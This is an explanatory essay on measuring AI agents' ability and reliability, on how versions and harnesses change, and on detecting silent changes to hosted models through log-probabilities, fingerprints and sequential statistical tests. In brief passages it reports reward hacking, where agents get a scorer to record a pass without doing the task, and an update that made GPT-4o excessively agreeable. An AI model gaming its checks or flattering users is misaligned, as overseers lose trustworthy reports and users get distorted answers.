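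For a buyer with one job in mind, the subject scores matter more than the overall score. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone Astra has 164 and Fable 167. A software company that chose by the overall score would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score. Neither score measures how well a model handles a specific task such as refunds.

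### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability in human working time, a unit that needs no calibration against other models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR measures how long the tasks take people by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, though for some tasks it has to use experts' estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the scoring program to record a pass without doing the task, and METR counts those runs as failures. It then fits a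 curve to the agent's success rate. The curve has the same form as the item-response formula, except that the logarithm of the human time replaces the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon replaces the ability.

METR published unusually full details for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model from November 2025, in a report that OpenAI had to approve before publication. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, and its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, so raising the odds of success from even to 4 to 1 required tasks about 5.4 times shorter. If the same curve held all the way, a 99% chance of success would require tasks about 270 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 36 seconds long. This is only a rough extrapolation. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. But the calculation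 gives an idea of how far a model with a horizon of nearly three hours may be from doing even short tasks unsupervised.

The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, like a freelancer or a new employee, and someone who already knew the code would often be quicker. Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals that a program can check, and METR finds that agents do worse on messier work. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent may pass some every time and fail others every time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed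 another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's time-horizon estimates have wide margins of error. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 95% interval runs from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes for the 50% horizon, and from 9 to 80 minutes for the 80% horizon. Those intervals alone don't show whether the model is better than GPT-5. The order of the two models is more trustworthy than either horizon, though, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models in the same direction. When METR removed seven problematic tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, and GPT-5's rose by about the same percentage.

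Changing the harness made a bigger difference than moving from one model to the next. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with METR's harness, but less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex harness. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differed slightly. METR suspects OpenAI designed Codex for a different way of working, probably one closer to how customers use the model.

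METR is running out of tasks that the strongest models fail. It needs plenty of these to find the task length at which an agent fails half the time. If the agent passes almost everything, a handful of failures determines the whole curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, but the latest models failed relatively few of them. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released the following month, ran from 5 hours to 66 hours.

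Technical choices also matter more when failures are scarce. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) discusses a mistake in regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' less. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a published horizon, but it attributes such gaps to limited capacity and says it never promised full coverage.

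The horizon is stronger as evidence of a trend. According to Epoch AI, a gain of about 5 points on the index went with a doubling of the horizon when the index began. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which matches the faster of the two trends that METR uses in its forecasts. The slower one, fitted over more years, doubles every seven months. The two measures are built differently and both show ability growing quickly, but neither measures whether a model will perform consistently from one day to the next.

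### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure reliability directly and see whether it had improved along with ability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in early 2024 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

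Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data and the names in the tools, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model checked the record for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission. The team used these results to calculate twelve measures, each between 0 and 1.

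| Group | Measure | What it compares or counts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Passes and failures on repeated runs of a task |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | The kinds of action in different runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in different runs |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and similar quantities across runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail, divided by the normal rate |
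| Robustness | Environment | Success rate with changed formats, divided by the normal rate |
| Robustness | Wording | Success rate with reworded instructions, divided by the normal rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and result, averaged and subtracted from 1 |
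| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

The outcome measure is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's chance of passing a task. The gift-card agent scored 1, and the agent with a 0.9 chance of passing each task scored 0.64. The second agent would pass the same task five times in a row only 59% of the time.

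With only five runs per task, however, the measure comes out too high on average. A task scores 1 if all five results match, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent with a 0.9 chance of success often succeeds in all five attempts, so its expected score is 0.71, even though its true score is 0.64. The expected score is always 0.2 plus 0.8 times the true score, so an agent that succeeds half the time at random would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Improvements therefore look a fifth smaller than they are, but a large one would still be visible.

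Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of releases, the models' success rates rose much more than their overall reliability, the average of their scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The models of all three companies were about equally reliable.

The average combines measures that behaved very differently. Outcome consistency stayed low even in the newest models, which often failed tasks they had solved on another run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Costs also varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA, so a company could not easily budget for them.

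Most models coped well with the kinds of broken tools and changed data formats that the team tried. Their scores on these two measures were already close to the maximum, which limited how much the overall average could rise. Rewording the instructions still hurt some models badly, though the newest generally did a little better. This is an odd weakness in agents that can recover from a failed connection, and customers vary their wording much more often than connections fail.

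Calibration improved noticeably, particularly in Claude models, so an agent's stated confidence is now closer to its average success rate. But an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help identify the failures. Telling likely failures from likely successes requires discrimination, which improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models were worse. The retailer would care more about discrimination, because it would let the agent pass doubtful refunds to an employee.

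The newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is the mistake the retailer would least want a model to make unsupervised.

The study is good evidence that reliability should be measured separately from ability, and weaker evidence of how slowly reliability improves. Twenty-six airline tasks is a small sample, each benchmark used only one harness, and another team might reasonably weight the measures differently. But the team set the models' randomness to zero where the developers allowed it. Agents in normal use often run with some randomness, so they may be less consistent than the agents tested.

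### Whether enough capability would make reliability redundant

As long as models sometimes fail, two agents with the same success rate can differ in ways that matter, because an owner can plan around failures on recognisable tasks, as with the gift-card refunds, but not around random ones. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that it will improve as ability does, since a model that succeeds at everything is perfectly consistent and can correctly report total confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree about the perfect model, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and will probably remain so, since researchers keep writing harder tests.

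Their own formula shows how far each side is right. For a given average success rate s, outcome consistency is lowest when the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task, and that minimum is (2s − 1)². At a success rate of 70%, consistency can be anywhere from 0.16 to 1. At 90% the range is 0.64 to 1, and at 99% it is 0.96 to 1. So for routine work that an agent has almost mastered, measuring outcome consistency separately adds little. For something like Sierra's imaginary bank, where the best score is close to 50%, the success rate gives almost no information about consistency. Robustness has no such lower limit. An agent could pass every task as written and fail when customers phrase their requests differently, and a retest in the original words would not detect this.

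A different objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should give different answers each time, and an agent that varies its approach may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users drop or reweight the measures that don't suit their purpose. They would also require more reliability from agents that do more on their own. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can put up with an inconsistent assistant, while a customer-service agent's mistake reaches the customer directly.

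### The same model in successive harnesses

Rabanser and colleagues kept the harness fixed and changed the model, while Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, kept the model fixed and changed the harness. Harnesses change far more often than models, though programmers often complain that their AI assistant has got worse after an update and usually blame the model. The five open-source coding harnesses in the study had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, while established tools such as Microsoft's VS Code editor had fewer than one. Some updates install automatically.

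The team tested 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the same model each time. The number of bugs fixed did not increase significantly from the earliest releases to the latest. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, the pieces of text by which model providers charge, so the customer would have paid more for the same result. Some early versions did better than more elaborate later ones.

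Releases with many new features tended to fix more bugs, at a higher cost. The changes most often associated with worse results were to the part of the harness that connects to the model and the part that decides how much of the earlier conversation the model sees. The project's automatic tests caught none of the declines that the team documented. Those tests check whether the harness's code works, not whether the agent does good work with it.

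With 50 tasks, the margin of error on one release's score can reach 14 points, so Ben Sghaier and colleagues could have missed a modest gain, though a steady climb over 35 releases would have been hard to miss. Their results cover one harness, and the tasks come from a benchmark with many faulty tests. Even so, the results show that naming the model does not fully describe what a tester ran, so a retailer that updates its harness has a new system to test even if it keeps the same model.

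An agent can change even when its success rate stays the same. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) measured how often coding agents searched, read files, edited and ran tests across 143,209 runs. They found 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. In every pair, the two agents differed clearly on at least two of six measures of working style. When the researchers split each agent's runs in half and compared the halves, differences that large appeared only 6% of the time.

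Working style also changes from version to version. GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. Across successive Claude Opus models, the average fell from 47.2 to 33.2 and then rose to 47.6. Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the version. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to review its work after the last edit in 13% of runs on its lowest effort setting and 67% on its highest. Retail staff who have learned to spot trouble in an agent's log may have to learn again after an upgrade, even if the agent's score stays the same.

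### Scores for truthfulness, bias and safety

Buyers often also want to know whether a model is truthful and fair, and a company may quote one version's scores long after it has moved to another. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores carry over to later versions. They ran five benchmarks of truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and refusals on three successive generations from each of four families of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Every model answered the same 200 questions per benchmark, in three prompt formats.

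From one generation to the next, scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down. In a simulation where nothing changed between generations, chance alone produced an average change of 2.2 points, so chance was not the main cause of the observed changes. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 steps between generations, almost as often as they rose.

Qwen had one of the most erratic records. Its score on a test of social bias went from 40.7% to 65.0% and back to 43.0%, and its truthfulness score went from 42.5% to 51.3%, then down to 24.7%. Mistral's truthfulness score stayed within about a point of 51% throughout. Assuming that each new version would score about the same as the last would have worked for Mistral's truthfulness but led to large errors for Qwen, and nobody could have known this in advance.

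Some of these swings may not reflect changes in truthfulness or bias. Fan and colleagues stopped every answer after 64 tokens, even in the format that asked the model to reason before choosing, so a model that had learned to reason at greater length could score lower as a result. Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions, and two of those used labels generated by a simple rule. The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and the team ran them in compressed form. The results are weak evidence of how much the leading commercial models change. They do support the narrower conclusion that a score applies only to the version tested, and that whoever publishes it should give the exact version and test date.

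### From the trend to one user's version

If the retailer rejected every refund agent a year ago, the rise in ability across versions is a good reason to test again. If a supplier quotes a score for a model two generations old, its newest model can probably do better than that score. Since success rates have risen faster than consistency, the retailer should expect a new version's best work to improve more than its consistency.

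The trend is a much poorer guide to the particular model a user has. The lines in Epoch AI's index run through record-setting models, and many people use other models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant twelve days later. In the September data, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 points and GPT-5.5 Instant scores 143.6, a gap of more than a year's progress at the frontier. By that measure, the Instant version was roughly as capable as the best models of early 2025. A later release in the same family can also score lower, as xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta did in April with 149.2 points, after Grok 4.20 had scored 152.1 in February, although their intervals overlap. If a company keeps an old version in service, as it may for good reasons, that version does not improve when newer ones do.

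The retailer therefore has to compare its current version with the new one on its own tasks and in its own harness. This assumes that a version name refers to one fixed system, which is not always true of a hosted model. Suppose the old version passes 90 of the retailer's 100 test requests and the new one passes 93. The new version passes eight requests that the old one failed and fails five that the old one passed. A split of eight to five could easily be chance, so the retailer should run those thirteen requests several more times on both versions. If the five new failures persist, the retailer should address them before upgrading, even if the new version passes more requests overall, because employees may have stopped checking that work.

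## Checking a live service for unannounced changes

A company that uses a hosted model can test it at any time but cannot inspect the computers that run it. If the answers change, the company has to find out whether the underlying system changed, and then whether it got worse. The best-known dispute about a live AI service arose because people treated evidence of a change as evidence of a decline.

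### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5. In one test, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. In another, they gave the models 50 easy programming problems and sent each answer directly to an automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed fell from 52% to 10%. The study seemed to confirm many users' suspicion that GPT-4 had got worse.

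Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. When every right answer is yes, a model that can't recognise primes scores 100% if it always guesses yes and 0% if it always guesses no, so its score can collapse without any loss of ability.

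The programming result was also misleading. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the judge could not run code that contained them. In a revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues removed the marks and judged the code again. On this second test, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, a gain of 18 points instead of the apparent fall of 42.

They also added composite numbers to the prime test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. If half the numbers were prime and the results on primes stayed as before, the March version got about 70% of the composites right. The June version got nearly all of them right, but only because it called almost every number composite. The March version therefore did somewhat better than guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor had found the two versions equally bad, perhaps because they left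 out composites with any factor below 30 so that a model couldn't score by recognizing even numbers.

The June version of GPT-4 no longer gave the useful step-by-step reasoning that the prompt asked for, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4. But this doesn't show that it had lost the ability. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a model gets its abilities from its long and expensive initial training, which developers do not repeat. Developers regularly fine-tune the model, which is cheaper and affects which abilities appear in response to a given prompt. A different prompt might have brought the old performance back. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later listed prompt sensitivity first among three hard problems in evaluating language models, ahead of construct validity and contamination.

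A user may not care whether a model has lost an ability or only responds differently to a prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that if a company has built its software around one prompt and that prompt stops working, the software fails either way. The prompt is one of the conditions of a task, so GPT-4 became less competent at the task as Chen and colleagues set it, though it may have remained just as capable.

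An average can also hide most of a change. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of all the questions must therefore have gone from right to wrong in the June version, and at most 4.0% from wrong to right. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

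Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice, which was the study's most useful control but received little attention. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. The 27% difference is far above both, so the model really had changed. A tester can detect a change just by comparing the observed difference with the variation of an unchanged system, but detecting a decline also requires a valid measure of success and usually many more runs.

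### Whether the name still refers to the same system

Chen and colleagues knew they were comparing two versions because OpenAI offered each under a dated name. An undated name does not show when the version has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same undated name. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed. Neither this study nor the others in the same review reported the smallest change it could have detected (its resolution), so a finding of "no change" from any of them would be hard to interpret.

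Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that people can reuse an evaluation only if the model's name still refers to the configuration that the testers evaluated. A configuration includes the model's weights, any hidden instructions, the safety filters, the sampling settings and the software and hardware that run it. They call a claim about a system "bound" if the name leads to the same configuration throughout the period, region and group of users for which people will rely on the claim, and "unbound" otherwise. An unbound claim may be true of the system tested in March, but nobody can find out in June whether they are using that system.

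Ordinary software mostly avoids this problem. A security auditor can record a program's hash, a short code computed from its contents, and anyone can later check that their copy has the same hash. Users of a hosted model have no equivalent check. If the retailer's agent scores 90% in March and a second laboratory gets 82% in June, the first test may have been wrong, the second laboratory may have used a different method, or the provider may have changed the system. In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the model kept the same name throughout.

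Dated model names are supposed to solve this, and Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether they do. OpenAI sends a code with some responses, called the system fingerprint, which it describes as identifying the configuration that produced the response. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes, 11,600 for each of six model names, four of them dated. They sent the same prompt from the same account in batches of 100, with the randomness set to zero.

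No model name had a stable code. The undated name gpt-4.1 returned 223 different codes, and the most common appeared in only 7.2% of responses. Even the steadiest, the dated gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37 codes, and the most common appeared in 18.8% of responses. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that users cannot tell from OpenAI's codes whether they are still reaching the configuration that someone evaluated.

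That conclusion is sound, but the data track labels and don't show how much the models' behaviour changed. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, and it has marked the field as deprecated. A new code might mean a retrained model or only a different group of machines. If every such difference made an evaluation unusable, almost no test of a hosted model would stay valid for a day. Ristea and Mavroudis's definition counts only materially different configurations, but the codes don't show which differences are material.

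A provider could show whether a model has changed by running it in secure hardware that signs each response with a key tied to particular weights and software. Any change would then alter the signed record. This requires cooperation from the provider and hardware that AI companies have not deployed at commercial scale, so for now customers have to infer changes from the model's responses.

### Log-probability tracking

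An inexpensive way to check for unannounced changes uses the log-probabilities that some providers return with the text. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities, so 50% becomes about −0.69. Most changes to a model shift these values slightly, even when the chosen token stays the same. A customer who sees only the text can't detect a change until it alters a word.

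Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use this in a test with four steps.

1. Send the model a one-letter prompt, "x", and ask for one token of output, with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.

2. Repeat the request, say ten times now and ten times later. A single pair isn't enough because the values fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model. Providers process many customers' requests together, on different machines, and this causes tiny numerical differences.

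3. Average each token's log-probability within each set of ten, and find the distance between the two sets. Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −2.80 in the earlier set and −0.53, −1.10 and −2.75 in the later one. The gaps are 0.03, 0.10 and 0.05, so the average distance is 0.06.

4. Find out whether chance could produce that distance. Pool the twenty responses, divide them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate the distance again. Do this a thousand times. If only 3 of the 1,000 random divisions give a distance of 0.06 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the model has probably changed. This is a permutation test, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the fluctuations.

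Chauvin and colleagues measured the test's sensitivity on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They fine-tuned some copies, deleted parameters from others and added random noise to the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models, the test scored 0.915. It could often detect one step of fine-tuning on one example. A comparison test that repeated 100 algebra questions from MMLU scored 0.878.

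The costs differed far more than the accuracy. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an hourly check costs $0.14 a year with log-probabilities and $332 a year with the algebra questions. An earlier method that compares samples of longer text costs $146 a year and scored only 0.670.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. They had no record of real changes, so they replaced the permutation test with a much stricter rule. They compared each day's responses with those of the day before, and flagged a change only if the distance between them was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average and greater than 1.0. A distance of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule would have missed small updates.

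They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because the published weights are fixed. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details. One of the latter, Nebius, did say it made changes regularly. The rule is strict enough that chance is unlikely to explain most of the 37, but nobody has confirmed what happened.

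None of the 37 was on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. Those endpoints included gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for which Ristea and Mavroudis recorded 129 different codes the following spring. The two studies cover different months, so they can't be matched directly, but they suggest that a provider's labels can change often while the model's behaviour stays roughly the same.

The main limitation is access, since only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 endpoints on OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, which makes each check more expensive. A provider could recognise the one-letter prompt and send it to an unchanged copy of the model. The test could also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes long answers shorter.

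Even when the test works perfectly, it detects change but doesn't measure quality. It can't distinguish a repaired fault from a new one, so the retailer can't tell from a shift in the response to "x" whether refunds will go wrong. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the test as a trigger for more expensive ones.

### Methods that need only the output text

Newer methods don't need log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost equally likely. With the randomness set to zero, a model should always produce its most likely token, but on these prompts small numerical fluctuations can change which token that is, so the output varies. After even a slight change to the model, it usually produces the same token every time.

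They find such prompts by trial and error, sending each short candidate three times and keeping those that get more than one answer. They then monitor five of them with three requests each. If both tokens are equally likely, the three answers to a prompt will match a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand, so if it does happen, the model has very probably changed.

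This method scored 0.90 on the same scale, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The team found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. They also checked a separate group of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, though the endpoints and the rules for flagging a change differed. One of the eight changes has a public explanation. The hosting company Together AI had announced that it would send requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different, larger one. Customers who hadn't read the announcement would have seen the same model name as before.

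A retailer that buys through a reseller may also want to know whether it is getting the model it pays for. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick at random from a short list of items such as numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some items more often than others, and these patterns differ even between models from the same company. They record 1,000 answers to each of five prompts from a trusted source, usually the developer's own service, and compare them with the reseller's 50 answers to each prompt. The 250 requests to the reseller cost between $0.003 and $0.048, depending on the model. For the four models in their cost analysis, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over 15 possible substitutes and the real model.

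For some models, however, a different hidden instruction or sampling setting was enough to make a reseller fail the test even though it was using the right model. A failed test by itself is therefore weak evidence of fraud, but it is a reason to ask the reseller for an explanation.

A dishonest reseller might recognise prompts like these and answer them with the real model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending ordinary user questions, once each. They also put each question to their own copy of the model many times, and rank the reseller's answer among the copy's answers by how predictable the wording is to that copy. If the reseller uses the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If its answers cluster at one end over many questions, it is using something else. The method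 works only for open-weight models, because the tester needs a copy.

### Benchmarks that run every day

To detect a decline, testers have to repeatedly give the live system tasks and grade the results. This is also the practical way to monitor a finished product such as a coding assistant, because users can't see its log-probabilities or hidden instructions. Several public trackers now do this.

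aistupidlevel.info's *AI drift detection* describes coding tests that run every four hours. Each round has seven tasks, six of them repairs to existing software, with seven attempts at each. The tracker also runs longer reasoning sessions daily and follows each group of tests separately, since a model can get worse at one thing and stay the same at another. The main cost is money. Chauvin and colleagues mention an earlier project, DailyBench, that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

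A tracker needs a baseline to compare each result with. Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, sets a separate baseline for each model version, using the median score from its first 14 days. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the baseline was about 54% for Opus 4.6 and about 65% for Opus 4.7. Brown then reported a recent fall to about 52%, which is about 13 points below the Opus 4.7 baseline but only about 2 points below the Opus 4.6 baseline.

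The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks the 52% is based on. If it came from one day with 50 tasks, it would be about two standard errors below the baseline, which sometimes happens by chance. If it came from a week of such days, it would be about five standard errors below, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Brown describes it as both today's rate and a week-long slide, which leaves the number of tasks unclear. Brown also sells a service that makes it easy to switch between models, and so benefits when customers worry about drift. Even if the fall is real, a change to Claude Code's harness could have caused it without any change to the model.

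SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark used here, has many broken tasks, but they matter less for monitoring than for comparing models. A task that no correct solution can pass lowers the score equally before and after a change. Including it wastes money and makes the test less sensitive, but doesn't create a false decline.

Nerf Bench, another public tracker, treats a fixed range of 90% to 110% of a product's launch score as normal and looks for two results in a row outside it. For a product that scored 80% at launch, the range is 72% to 88%. The rule is easy to understand and avoids flagging trivial differences. But a fall from 80% to 77% stays inside the range however many tasks the tracker runs, even though it would mean 30 more mistakes a day for a product that handles 1,000 refunds a day.

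### How many runs it takes to detect a decline

A tracker without such a band could detect that fall, but only with a surprising number of runs. A test's power is the probability that it detects a decline that has really happened. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, the number of independent runs needed before the change, and again after it, is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

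The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 comes from the power, and the 0.03 is the size of the fall. At 50 runs a day, the tracker would need 59 days of data from each side of the change, and by then the provider might have changed the system again. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take only about 290 runs on each side, or six days.

Repeating the same tasks before and after the change helps, as it does when two agents take the same benchmark. If the agent's result is uncertain on only a fifth of the tasks, and it has an even chance of success on each of those, about 870 runs before the change and 870 after it are enough. The tester has to run every task equally often, and the result applies only to those tasks. aistupidlevel.info's coding tests produce 294 attempts a day and would reach 2,900 in ten days, but they cover only seven tasks. They could show very precisely that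 a model had not got worse at those seven, even if it had got much worse at something else.

Testers also have to allow for harmless noise from changes that providers make to run models more cheaply. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* notes that some of these optimisations should, in theory, leave a model's answers identical, but rounding errors still change a few of them. A handful of newly failing tasks is therefore weak evidence of a decline. The paper proposes a statistical test for deciding when such a difference is too large to be noise.

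### False alarms

More frequent testing produces more false alarms. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If a tracker runs an independent test every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. A website that tests twenty unchanged products this way should expect about thirty false alarms a month, and each could start an argument about whether a company has secretly made its model worse.

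One remedy is to require stronger evidence each day before raising an alarm. Dividing the 5% daily false-alarm rate by 30 keeps the monthly risk of a false alarm below 5%. But with 50 tasks a day and a normal score of 80%, a day's score would then have to fall about 18 points below normal to trigger an alarm.

Another remedy is Nerf Bench's rule of waiting for two days in a row outside the band. If each day has an independent 5% chance of a false result, the chance of two in a row at some point in 30 days is about 7%. However, the rule takes longer to detect real declines. If a decline gives each day an even chance of falling outside the band, the first such day comes after two days on average, and the first two in a row after six.

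Both rules throw away information. Ten days in a row at 74% are strong evidence that an 80% product has got worse, although no single day is remarkable. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 and Chauvin and colleagues suggest for tracking models, adds up such small shortfalls. With 50 tasks a day and a baseline of 80%, a reasonable version is

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 80 − today's score − 2.8)

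The 2.8 is an allowance, equal to half the standard error of a day's score, which keeps ordinary variation from building up. The tracker raises an alarm when the total passes 28. If the scores on four days are 76, 82, 70 and 74, the total goes to 1.2, back to 0, then to 7.2 and 10.4. If the product's true success rate has fallen to 74%, the total rises by an average of 3.2 points a day and passes 28 after about nine days. If nothing has changed, the total keeps returning to zero. False alarms then occur roughly once every year and a half, and the risk of one in any 30 days is below 5%.

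The chart still takes about a month to detect a fall from 80% to 77%. It also depends heavily on the baseline. Running 50 tasks a day for fourteen days gives a baseline with a standard error of 1.5 points, so a product with a true rate of 78% could easily start with a baseline of 80%. The chart would then give a false alarm about every ten weeks, even if the product never changed. A tracker should therefore run more tasks in its first weeks than in the weeks that follow.

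Even a well-calibrated chart eventually gives a false alarm. Another kind of sequential test limits the risk of ever giving one by treating the evidence as a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and bets each day that the product has got worse, at odds that would be fair if it had not. If nothing has changed, the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 5%, so setting the alarm at $20 limits the total false-alarm risk to 5%. However, the tester tends to lose money while the product is stable, so a decline that begins after a year without change takes longer to detect. The cumulative-sum chart avoids this delay because its total never falls below zero.

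The retailer can reduce both problems by combining the two kinds of monitoring. An hourly check for changes costs almost nothing and gives the date of any change it finds. The retailer then needs to compare its refund agent before and after that date only once, instead of testing it every day. It should still rerun its own tasks occasionally, because the check covers only the model and not the rest of the agent. It also has to collect the earlier results while the old system is still running, since the provider may not offer that system again.

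## Cases in which quality fell after release

Outside testers can sometimes show that a service got worse, but they can rarely find out why. The developer can, because it has the logs and knows what it changed. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to user complaints with several detailed accounts of what went wrong. These accounts are good evidence of causes but weaker evidence of how much harm the faults did, because each company was investigating itself.

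### Three bugs in Claude's servers

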